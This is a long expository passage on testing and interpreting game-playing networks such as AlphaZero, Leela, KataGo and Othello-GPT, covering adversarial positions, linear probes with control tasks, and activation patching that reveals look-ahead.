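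The rates also depend on how testers choose the positions. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered and combined the positions with the largest disagreements between a board and its rotated copy. With Leela at 1,600 simulations, this raised the share of disagreements above 0.75 from 0.01% to as much as 0.2% in the best of three runs. An engine that looks almost perfectly consistent on random positions may therefore look worse when testers search for its mistakes.

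### Adding stones that should not matter

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test in Go. They added one or two stones to a position at points where the stones were useless, then checked whether KataGo's evaluation or choice of move changed. They used a stronger setting of KataGo, with 800 simulations, to check whether the stones were really irrelevant and whether the new move was a serious mistake.

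In one example, Black can kill a large white group by playing at the bottom edge, and KataGo finds this move with 50 simulations. After the researchers add two meaningless stones elsewhere, KataGo saves four black stones instead, which gains much less territory.

With 50 simulations, the researchers could make KataGo choose a bad move in 13 of 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program, had played against itself, and badly misjudge a position in 11 of the 19. But they needed only one position that worked per game, and an average game offered about 600,000 altered positions to try. The success rate therefore shows that a computer search can easily find such mistakes, but it doesn't show that they are common.

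Three amateur players checked a random sample of 100 examples from all the experiments. They quickly agreed that the extra stones were meaningless in 90% of them. They recognised all the bad moves chosen by networks without search, but only 70% of those chosen with search, which tended to be subtler.

The order of moves caused part of the problem. The networks receive recent moves as well as the board, so an added stone looks like the latest move and can make the network favor moves away from the fight that matters. Lan and colleagues reduced this effect by averaging the network's policy over two different move orders. Against KataGo's network, the success rate fell from 84% to 58% for one-stone attacks and from 100% to 89% for two-stone attacks. Wang and colleagues object that the altered history is unrealistic, because it implies that KataGo has just wasted a move. That makes the test less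 relevant to real games, but it still shows that KataGo's choice can depend on something that has no bearing on the right move.

### What a clean result leaves open

A single contradiction disproves a general claim, such as that Leela always evaluates equivalent positions alike, but not the weaker claim that Leela usually evaluates positions well. Passing every check proves very little, because a program that contained no chess knowledge and evaluated every position as 0 would pass all four of Fluri and colleagues' checks.

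Success on one check may not carry over to another either. In a separate experiment on forecasting, Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Strong contradictions between the two answers fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those between answers to different wordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. The rise was only about five of 104 questions and may be chance, but there was no sign of a general improvement.

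A failed attack is equally hard to interpret. During the arms race, some versions of KataGo seemed to resist the adversaries trained against them. The final adversary then beat all those versions, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable attack on a top chess engine. This is weak evidence that no such attack exists, because it is unclear how seriously anyone has tried to find one. Wang and colleagues left other games to future work, but they say their method could be built on any AlphaZero-style training system. Leela Chess Zero, which is such a system, should therefore be a suitable target. Stockfish has no policy network for the adversary's search to use, so an attack on it would need a different way to predict its moves.

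Results from smaller games suggest that self-play is more fragile in some games than in others. *GARIP* (2026) trained new opponents against self-taught players of several board games. In Connect Four and Othello, a modified form of self-play produced players that were harder to beat. In Animal Shogi, a small relative of chess, ordinary self-play did best, and a new opponent won only 25% of the time. The training runs were short and the games much simpler than chess, so these results can't establish what would happen in chess itself.

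The contradictions in Leela's and Stockfish's evaluations do not amount to an attack, because Fluri and colleagues did not show how an opponent could steer a game into the positions where they occur. Fortresses come closer, since players can sometimes reach them on purpose. But a fortress usually lets a player draw from a worse position, whereas the trick against KataGo lets a player who loses to amateurs beat it.

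## Reading concepts from a network's internal state

Most of the tests so far looked only at what a player does. With a neural network, researchers can also record every number it computes while choosing a move, which they can't do with a grandmaster. These numbers are called activations. Each layer of AlphaZero's network has 16,384 of them, and none are labeled. Researchers usually use probing to check whether activations represent a concept that people have a name for.

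### How a probe works

Researchers first label a large set of positions, for example with a short program that checks each one for a passed pawn. They run the positions through the network without changing it and record the activations of one layer. Then they fit a simple model, called a probe, to predict the label from those activations, and score it on positions they did not use for fitting.

For a yes-or-no concept, a linear probe calculates

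p = σ(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The z's are the activations, and fitting sets the weights w and the constant b. The result p is the estimated probability that the concept is present, so the probe classifies the concept as present when the sum inside the brackets is positive. For a concept with a numerical value, such as an engine's score for king safety, the probe leaves out σ and predicts the number directly.

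Suppose a layer has only two activations, and fitting gives w₁ = 2, w₂ = −1 and b = −1. Here are four new positions:

| z₁ | z₂ | 2z₁ − z₂ − 1 | p | Probe's answer | Passed pawn on the board? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | yes | no |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.27 | no | no |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.88 | yes | yes |

The probe is right in three positions out of four. Guessing would get half of them, so some researchers rescale accuracy to 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. This probe scores 0.5. For numerical concepts, the usual measure is

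r² = 1 − (sum of the probe's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

Again, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than a constant guess.

### What a layer can add to the input

A network computes every layer from its input, so no layer can contain information about the board that the input lacked. For example, anyone who can see the board can work out whether there is a passed pawn, and a layer can only make that answer easier to read.

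In a position where each side has one bishop, let x₁ be 1 if White's bishop is on a light square and −1 if it is on a dark one, and let x₂ be the same for Black's. The concept is whether the bishops are on opposite colours, which often helps the weaker side to draw. A weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. But if some layer contains an activation equal to x₁ × x₂, a linear probe on that layer can classify all four. The improvement from 75% to 100% shows that the network has computed the product.

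A more flexible probe would make this comparison uninformative. A tiny neural network can calculate max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂), which is 2 when the colours match and 0 when they differ. It needs only the raw input, so its perfect score would not be evidence about the network under study. Many researchers therefore use linear probes and compare each layer with a probe fitted to the input.

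### When concepts become readable in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero for the concepts they had taken from Stockfish 8 and those they had written themselves. The positions came from 100,000 human games, although AlphaZero had trained on no human games. The researchers trained most probes on about 100,000 positions and tested them on a separate 30,000. They penalised the size of each probe's weights so that the probe relied on only a small share of the activations. They repeated the process for each of the 20 layers and at many points during AlphaZero's million training steps.

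Early in training, probes can barely predict Stockfish 8's total score for a position. The r² starts to climb after 16,000 steps and levels off at 128,000, and many other concepts begin to rise at around 32,000. A second training run gave much the same picture. By then the concepts appear at different depths:

| Concept | Where linear probes can read it after training |
| --- | --- |
| Stockfish 8's total score | r² above 0.75 after ten layers |
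| Whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move | accuracy rises throughout the network |
| Stockfish 8's scores for threats and for material imbalance | accuracy peaks in an early layer, then drops |
| Number of pieces each side has | every layer, and the raw input |
| Pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop | poor accuracy even at its peak |

The checkmate threat is good evidence that the network looks at least one move ahead without search. The rise is gradual partly because each convolution combines information only from neighbouring squares, so a bishop's path across the board takes several layers to compute.

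A drop in later layers is harder to interpret. The network may have used the information and discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

The probe's own limits can also cause low scores. In principle, a linear probe can always calculate the difference between White's and Black's piece counts if a weighted sum gives each count, because it can subtract one sum from the other. Yet the probes could predict the difference only after AlphaZero had trained. McGrath and colleagues attribute this to the penalty on weights, which kept the probes from using enough of the activations. They suspect that the same penalty lowered the scores for concepts involving pawns, because there are usually more pawns than pieces of any other type.

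McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish 8's total score was furthest off. In 12 of them, the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's score doesn't account for such captures because its search handles them. The probe was trained to predict that score, but its input was the network's activations, which did take the captures into account.

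A probe can find only the concepts that someone thought to look for, so the team also broke down each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns without labels. One pattern in the third layer tracks the number of enemy pieces that can move to each square. Most patterns in the later layers remain unexplained, so the readable concepts may cover only a small part of what the network computes.

### How the weight on material changes

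A related analysis ignores the layers and asks how well human concepts predict AlphaZero's evaluation v. McGrath and colleagues fitted

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₆c₆ + b)

where the c's are six Stockfish 8 scores, for material, imbalance, king safety, mobility, space and threats, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. They scaled the six scores to have the same spread, which makes the weights comparable, and repeated the fit at different points in training.

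Material gains weight first, at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility follow from 32,000, and space gains weight later, though its weight stays small. In an article about the study, ChessBase writes that the weight on material falls again while king safety rises, and compares this to a beginner who starts by counting pieces. In a separate fit that used only piece counts, the piece values approached the usual ones after 128,000 steps.

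These weights show which human terms predict the evaluation, but the network may not use those terms itself. The side with more material usually has more mobility, so the fit can shift weight between the two with little effect on its predictions. The order in which the weights appear is stronger evidence, because Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the study, reached a similar view by a different method.

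### Kramnik's reading of the games

Kramnik received 100 games from each of three pairings between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training, and he wrote down his impressions before he saw the team's measurements. He thought the version at 16,000 training steps valued the pieces crudely and lost material in exchanges, while the version at 32,000 valued them soundly. He also thought the version at 64,000 steps evaluated king safety better than the one at 32,000, which overestimated its own attacks. The version at 128,000 seemed to him better still at predicting which attacks would succeed, and it sometimes accepted sacrificed material and then defended successfully.

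He also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play. To test this, he chose ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones, and the team played 1,000 games from each set for each pair of versions. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, AlphaZero gained 365 rating points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000, it gained 152 and 123. The first difference, 22 points, could easily be chance. The second, 29 points, is less likely to be, but ten openings per set is a small sample, and the team calls the result circumstantial.

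The rest of the opening analysis compares AlphaZero's preferences with five centuries of human games. The earliest recorded players nearly always began with 1. e4, and alternatives became popular later. AlphaZero, by contrast, started with all 20 first moves about equally likely and then narrowed its choice. But its initial weights are random, so almost any learning would have had this effect, and the contrast provides little evidence about how it came to understand openings.

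AlphaZero adopted many standard opening moves between roughly 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, about when many concepts became readable. Four training runs then settled on different replies to the Ruy Lopez opening (1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5). Two gave about 90% of the probability to 3...Nf6, the Berlin Defence, which Kramnik had made popular among top players. The other two preferred the older 3...a6 almost as strongly. McGrath and colleagues see little theoretical difference between the two moves. Networks can therefore learn much the same concepts and still play differently.

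### King safety in Stockfish's network

*Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) probes Stockfish 14.1, which can use either a neural network or a hand-written evaluation. The network is small, and its later layers have eight versions for different numbers of pieces. Pálsson and Björnsson therefore compared only the input and the output of the first hidden layer, using 100,000 positions from a set generated by Leela Chess Zero.

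Every concept was easier to read after the first layer than before it. The gain was largest for Stockfish's "winnable" concept, which lowers the score in endgames known to be hard to win. The probe's accuracy for this concept more than quadrupled, while its accuracy for the concept of space hardly improved. Every measurement used the same kind of probe, so the gain must come from what the layer computes.

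King safety was hard to read, and it also contributed little when the researchers tried to predict the network's evaluation from the hand-written terms:

| Term | Contribution to r², network | Contribution to r², hand-written evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |

(Contributions of this kind should add up to the r² of the full prediction. All the network's contributions, including the smaller ones not shown here, add up to 0.75, but the paper also says that the terms explain less than half of the variation. The two figures are hard to reconcile.)

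Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network had found a better way to judge king safety, though the poor result alone might suggest that it had not learned the concept. They examined positions in which the two evaluations differed on who was clearly ahead, and found that the hand-written one often exaggerated the danger from a rook or queen near the king.

That conclusion is reasonable, but it comes from the evaluations, not the probes. If a high probe score meant that a network had a concept and a low score meant that it had a better one, no result could count against the network. The paper also doesn't report how often each evaluation was right. The probe shows only that the network contains little linearly readable information about king safety as Stockfish's programmers defined it.

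### Random labels as a control

A high score has its own problem, because the probe may have done the work. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check that researchers in other fields have since borrowed. They studied a language model called ELMo, and their probes predicted the part of speech of each word from its activations. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. No rule of grammar could help with these labels, so the probe had to memorise them. They defined

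selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random labels

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate, but the large neural probe can also learn nearly any labels it is given, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which one looks best. Linear probes were 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second.

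This does not carry over to chess in an obvious way, because most positions beyond the opening never recur, whereas words do. McGrath and colleagues fitted some probes to a random number for each position. No probe can predict fresh random numbers for new positions, so poor test results on this task prove very little. A closer equivalent would give each combination of the two kings' squares a random label. These combinations recur, so a probe could memorise the labels and apply them to new positions.

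*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks, still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes, though critics have found several weaknesses in it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best way to solve a control task is to memorise it, which makes it unlike the real task. This difference matters in the bishop example, where a probe with two hidden units has little room to memorise random labels but can work out from the raw input whether the bishops stand on opposite colours. The probe would look selective even though it, rather than the network, had computed the answer. Comparing the probe's accuracy on a layer with its accuracy on the raw input would reveal this, so that comparison is still needed when selectivity is reported.

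*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a different kind of misleading result. One of its probes got 74.5% on the random labels, which made it look the least selective, although other tests suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang's method assumes that success on random labels is due only to the probe, but a layer that preserves each word's identity also makes memorising easier. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure penalises probes that need a lot of data or a complicated rule, and it requires less tuning.

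### When one concept stands in for another

Comparing a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on random labels doesn't help much when concepts are correlated. Suppose 80% of positions with few pawns contain a passed pawn, compared with 20% of positions with many pawns, and the test uses equal numbers of both. A probe that reads only the number of pawns could then predict whether there is a passed pawn with 80% accuracy. On random yes-or-no labels it would score about 50%, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, would be a high 30 points, even if the network carried no information about passed pawns beyond the pawn count.

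A better control keeps the unwanted clue and removes everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control with language models. Its probes predict whether an internal state, recorded while a model writes out its reasoning, will produce a right answer when the researchers reuse it. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only the state's position in the reasoning. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among states from the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels, so they were detecting more than position.

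In the chess example, the tester would shuffle the passed-pawn labels among positions with the same number of pawns. The pawn-counting probe would still score 80%, so its selectivity would fall to zero. But this works only for clues the tester has thought of, and chess concepts overlap in many ways.

A probe that passes all of these controls is evidence only that the network encodes the concept, not that the network uses it. Researchers can look for use by testing the same concept in play or by intervening on the activations.

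### Probes and behaviour in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite edges with a chain of stones. The simplest useful pattern is the bridge, which is two of a player's stones with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of those cells, the player fills the other and connects the stones.

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, tested an AlphaZero-style program on a nine-by-nine board for nine such concepts. Seven were positive concepts, which are patterns that help a player connect or block. The other two were negative concepts, which describe cells that neither player should fill, such as dead cells, where a stone of either colour makes no difference to the result.

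For each concept, the researchers generated 2,500 boards and fitted linear probes to every layer. For the control, they rearranged the cells of each board according to a fixed scheme and fitted the probes again. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's method, this control keeps the labels the same and makes the boards meaningless as Hex positions. A linear probe on the raw input would do equally well on both versions, since the same weights would work once moved to the new cells. The difference in accuracy between the two versions therefore shows how much the network's processing of real Hex patterns helps.

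The behavioural tests used another 100 boards per concept. For the positive concepts, the opponent made a threat, and the program lost unless it answered with the move the concept required. For the negative concepts, the program had to finish the game without filling the marked cells.

| Concepts | Probes | Behaviour at the end of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bridges and other connections | high selectivity | uses them to win |
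| Ladders (long runs of forced moves along an edge) | easy to read, but low selectivity | uses them to win |
| Dead and captured cells | weaker than for most other concepts | still makes pointless moves in 25% of tests |

The two methods agree about bridges and seem to agree about dead cells, but the behavioural result for dead cells is hard to interpret. Training rewards only winning, so a program that is certain to win is not penalised for wasting a move, and it may play in dead cells even if it recognises them. From one won position, the program took longer than necessary to win in 49 of 100 games.

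The methods give different results for ladders. Probes detect ladders easily, and on raw accuracy alone ladders would have looked like one of the program's best-learned concepts. But control probes also do well, so selectivity is low. Lovering and colleagues suggest that both kinds of probe succeed because ladders lie along the edges and have few possible arrangements. The behavioural test shows that the program can handle ladders despite the low selectivity.

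The methods also gave different timings, with behaviour beginning to improve before the probe results did, roughly halfway through training. Lovering and colleagues' explanation is that the program can find the right reply by trying out moves, and the network comes to encode the pattern as it learns to imitate this search. The program passed more tests with search than with the network's policy alone, which supports their explanation. Good behaviour therefore doesn't prove that the network encodes a pattern, and a pattern it does encode may still go unused.

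Lovering and colleagues did not check whether the program makes mistakes on the same boards where the probe fails to detect the concept, so the two sets of results could improve together just because training improves everything about the program.

### Chess960 and the limits of a transferred probe

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, used probes to test whether a network still represents concepts in unfamiliar positions. They studied the largest imitation network of Ruoss and colleagues. Their standard positions came from six themes of the Strategic Test Suite, including knight outposts and control of the centre. For the unfamiliar positions, strong players labelled 240 positions from Chess960 games, 40 for each theme.

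The best of three types of probe identified pawn play in the centre with 85.68% accuracy on standard positions. When it was trained on standard positions and tested on Chess960, its accuracy fell to 74.59%. The researchers conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than abstract understanding, and describe the drop across all methods as 10–20%. Their table shows smaller drops. Across its 18 comparisons, accuracy falls by 1.5 to 11.7 points, with an average of 7.6, and only four drops reach ten points.

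The drop appears in all 18 comparisons, but the network may not be the cause. A probe learns which combination of activations goes with a theme in standard positions. If Chess960 positions shift those activations, the probe can fail even when a different probe could still read the theme. Two further tests are relevant to this question. The figures below are averages over the six themes.

| Probe | Learned and tested on standard chess | Learned on standard, tested on Chess960 | Learned and tested on both | Learned and tested on Chess960 |
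| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse vector | 82.1% | 73.9% | 82.8% | 72.0% |
| Logistic regression | 76.5% | 69.3% | 75.4% | 65.3% |
| Small neural network | 62.5% | 55.1% | 64.1% | 59.5% |

When the probes were trained on both kinds of position, most of the loss in accuracy disappeared, partly because standard positions probably made up about 70% of that test. But if the sparse-vector probe had still scored only 73.9% on the Chess960 part, it would have needed about 86% on the standard part to reach its overall score, four points more than before. The probe more likely got better at reading Chess960 positions, which would mean that the information had been in the network all along.

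A shortage of examples could easily explain the apparently contrary result in the last column, where two of the three probes did worse when trained only on Chess960. There were just 40 Chess960 examples of each theme, compared with about 100 in standard chess, and some of the 40 had to be kept for testing. A linear probe on this network has 1,024 weights to fit.

The probes' accuracy may also depend on the network's chosen move, because Lomasov and colleagues recorded activations for an input that includes that move as well as the position. One theme is the advance of the a-, b- and c-pawns, and a probe could do well on it by detecting that the chosen move starts on one of those columns. If the network chose such moves less often in Chess960, this clue would be present less often and the probe's accuracy would drop. They report no control task and no probe fitted to the raw input, so the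 size of this effect is unknown.

The same problem affects the study's other main claim, that the early layers represent chess as humans do and the later ones become "alien". Accuracy fell from 70–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. But the early layers are also closest to the input, where the position and the move are easiest to read. In the later layers of AlphaZero's network, some concepts also become harder to read, while checkmate threats become easier.

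The sparse-vector probe still scored 74% on Chess960 positions, where guessing should give about 50%. Memorisation of standard openings would not explain this. Some of what the probe had learned from standard positions evidently carried over, either the theme itself or a clue that accompanied it.

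## Changing a network's internal state to see what its moves depend on

Probes leave open whether a network uses a concept, so researchers also change some of its activations and see whether its moves change too.

### Copying activations from one position to another

One common method, *activation patching*, starts with a position and a slightly altered copy of it. Researchers run the network on both and record its activations. Then they run it on the original position again, but replace the activations at one place in the network with those from the altered position. The rest of the network calculates as usual, and the researchers compare the resulting move probabilities with those from the first run on the original position.

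Suppose White can sacrifice a knight and then give checkmate with a rook on h4. An imaginary network reduces the position to two activations. The first, a, is 1 if the rook can reach h4 and 0 if it can't. The second, b, is 0 if White is behind in material and 1 otherwise. The network gives the sacrifice a probability of

p = σ(4a + b − 3)

where σ is the same function as in the linear probe. In the altered position, an extra black pawn blocks the rook's path and puts White behind, so both activations fall to 0.

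| Run | a | b | 4a + b − 3 | Probability of the sacrifice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original position | 1 | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| Altered position | 0 | 0 | −3 | 5% |
| Original, with a from the altered position | 0 | 1 | −2 | 12% |
| Original, with b from the altered position | 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% |

The fourth column is the *log odds* of the sacrifice, ln(p / (1 − p)). Replacing *a* lowers the log odds by 4 and replacing *b* lowers them by only 1, so the choice depends mainly on whether the rook can reach h4. Log odds are more convenient than percentages because a drop of 1 takes a move's probability from 50% to 27%, but from 99% only to 97%.

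In a real network the activations have no labels, so researchers have to try changing them in many places. Recent versions of Leela Chess Zero make this easier because they are transformers that keep a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

### A future move in Leela's network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. They used only its policy, without search. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept those that met three conditions:

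- A tiny Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at most 10%.
- The large network gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The tiny network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, which made the reply fairly obvious.

About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained. In the main example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

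To make the altered positions, Jenner and colleagues added or removed a pawn or moved another piece. They chose changes that made the large network's policy much less likely to pick the winning move but hardly affected the tiny network's policy. The test therefore targets what the large network has learned and the tiny one hasn't.

In the example, the positions differ on h6, and patching that square has the largest effect in the early layers. In the late layers, patching g6 has the largest effect, because the network calculates a move's probability partly from the square where the piece lands. The surprising result is in the middle layers, where patching h4 has the largest effect even though no piece lands there until White's next turn.

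The rest of the puzzles show the same pattern. Jenner and colleagues found that patching the follow-up move's square in layer 10 lowers the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle lowers the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

The network also has to move the information from h4 to g6, which transformers do with *attention heads*. Each head has a 64-by-64 table of weights for how much information each square takes from every square. In one head in the 12th layer, the weight that carries information from the follow-up square to the first move's square is often the largest. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. It did more damage than removing the head's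 other 4,095 weights together. However, the effect was smaller in most puzzles, so the network presumably has other routes for this information.

Another 78 of the network's 360 heads connect squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. Jenner and colleagues took puzzles with longer solutions and stopped the heads for the piece making the follow-up move from carrying information out of its destination square. A rook could still reach h4, for example, but the network could no longer use these heads to work out what the rook attacks from there. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces or blocking a random square had little effect.

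Finally, a probe that receives the first move's destination can predict the follow-up's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. (In the conference version of the paper, Jenner and colleagues repeated the interventions on the network's estimate of its winning chances, with similar results.)

### What the selected puzzles can show

These results are good evidence that the network looks ahead in the selected puzzles. It computes its policy in a single pass, with no search program, yet its choice of first move depends on information about a move it would make a turn later.

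The selection of puzzles limits this conclusion. They were hard for the tiny network but solved by the large one, and most involved sacrifices. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before the selection. The effects are much weaker in the other 17%. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the network's strength in ordinary games comes from looking ahead, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They also did not test whether the network compares several lines of play, as a search would.

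Alternatively, the network may recognise patterns that span several moves. It may have learned from so many knight sacrifices followed by a rook check that it treats the whole arrangement, including an open path to h4, as one pattern. Disturbing h4 would then disrupt the pattern, just as it would disrupt a calculation. Positions with unusual geometry or slightly changed rules would better distinguish pattern recognition from calculation, because a general procedure for looking ahead should carry over to them more easily than stored patterns.

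### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) grouped puzzles for the same network by which moves land on the same square. The attention head in the 12th layer is most important when the opponent captures the piece that just moved and the player then moves somewhere else. In two of the other groups, patching any single head has little effect. Jenner and colleagues therefore seem to have found a mechanism that mainly handles sacrifices and captures, rather than one the network uses for every line.

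In most groups of longer puzzles, the player's third move also affects the choice of the first. The fourth has a weaker effect and appears to be near the limit of how far ahead the network looks. (Cruz counts moves by both sides, so the player's fourth move is the seventh in the paper.) The head responds to the same arrangement of squares whether it comes early or late in the line, which suggests that the network reuses one mechanism for different distances. But this head matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while a neighbouring head matters more in the others.

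Cruz also collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which the network chose about half the time. Disturbing the follow-up square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. This is some evidence that the network compares lines, although the effects are smaller than in the puzzles with one solution.

Probes can partly read the opponent's replies from the activations, but patching the squares where those replies land has no significant direct effect unless one of the player's own moves lands there too. The network may not use this information, or it may spread it over several places, so changing one makes little difference. Cruz accepts that the methods can miss distributed effects and can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

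### Correct moves that the final layer discards

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles that the network gets wrong. They fed each layer's activations directly into the part that produces the policy, which shows what move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer. In many puzzles, a middle or late layer ranks the correct move first, but the final output ranks another move higher. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles. Using the earlier study's filters, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles.

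Patching and removing the key attention weight had similar but somewhat weaker effects on the forgotten puzzles. The probe still predicted the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, the network's evaluation also gives better winning chances after the correct move than after the move its policy selects.

Most of the forgotten solutions are sacrifices, and the network usually replaces them with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that late layers favour safe play too strongly, so they shifted one late layer's activations in a direction that gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. This raised the share of puzzles solved in a general set of 10,000 from 88.6% to 92.4%, far more than shifts in random directions did. With the same change, the network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

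The recovery is good evidence that the preference for safety can suppress a correct move. But the edit does more than undo that suppression, because with it the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. Puzzles tend to reward aggressive moves, so almost any change that makes a network more aggressive might improve its score on them. In ordinary games, the final layer makes the network much stronger. The full network is rated 2268 in the researchers' tournament, compared with 1670 for the policy read from the second-to-last layer.

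Sandmann and colleagues conclude that finding an algorithm inside a network does not guarantee that the network will follow it. Likewise, information about a future move can influence the probabilities, and so count as used, even if something else decides the move.

### Editing the board inside Othello-GPT

Leela receives the whole board as its input, so these experiments concern future positions. Researchers have also edited the internal representation of the current board in networks that receive only a list of moves. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best known of these, Othello-GPT, a small network with GPT's design. It learned to predict legal Othello moves from game records alone, without being given the board or the rules.

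After the network was trained on 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training set.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the next step with a story. Someone playing Othello hears a voice outside calling out moves that are nearly always legal. The player goes outside and finds two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the current game. It seems obvious that the caller is using the grid, and the player could check by swapping a seed and listening for a change in the calls.

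Li and colleagues trained small neural networks, called probes, to read each tile as black, white or empty from the network's internal state. The probes' error rate was 1.7% in the best layer, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

Suppose it is Black's turn in Othello, and a row begins with an empty tile, a white disc and a black disc. Black can play on the empty tile because that traps the white disc. If the white disc were black, there would be nothing to trap in that direction. To make that change inside the network, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations step by step until the probe classified the disc as black, then let the network continue. They had to repeat the edit in later layers because those layers also draw on earlier activations that still encode the original board.

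If the network had ignored the edit, its predictions would have had more than 2.5 errors per board when checked against the edited position. With the best setting, they had about 0.1. The edits worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach, which makes it unlikely that the network was recalling similar games.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler way to make the edit. Linear probes had done badly at telling black discs from white ones, with error rates above 20%. The reason is that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Turning this into black or white also requires knowing whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't combine the two facts, just as it couldn't compare the colours of two bishops. With the labels "mine", "yours"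 and "empty", linear probes work well. To change a disc's owner, the researchers only had to add a multiple of the "mine" direction to the activations x in each layer:

x′ = x + α × p(mine)

Here p(mine) is the probe's direction for that tile, and α sets the size of the edit. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes attention heads that follow only one player's discs, which would help build such a record. These heads appear even in a single-layer network.

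*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) concludes from the linear edit that the stored board "causally determines the model's outputs". Li and colleagues claimed only that the board can control the network's behaviour in certain situations. Their wording fits the evidence better, since the experiments changed single tiles and measured legal moves. Othello-GPT was trained on random games, so nothing in its training favoured good moves and there was no skill to test.

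### Editing a board and a skill estimate in chess

Adam Karvonen did the same for chess in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024). He trained a small language model on the move lists of human games from Lichess, then used linear probes to find a representation of the board in its activations. Editing this representation changed which moves the model treated as legal.

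Player skill is another hidden property of human games that random Othello games lack. Strong and weak players choose different moves, so a model can predict the next move better if it estimates how good the players are. Karvonen found a direction in the activations that separates strong players from weak ones. Adding it to the activations during play increased the model's win rate by up to 2.6 times. The improvement was greatest in games that started with a series of random moves. Such openings look like the play of very weak players, so the model would normally continue with more weak moves.

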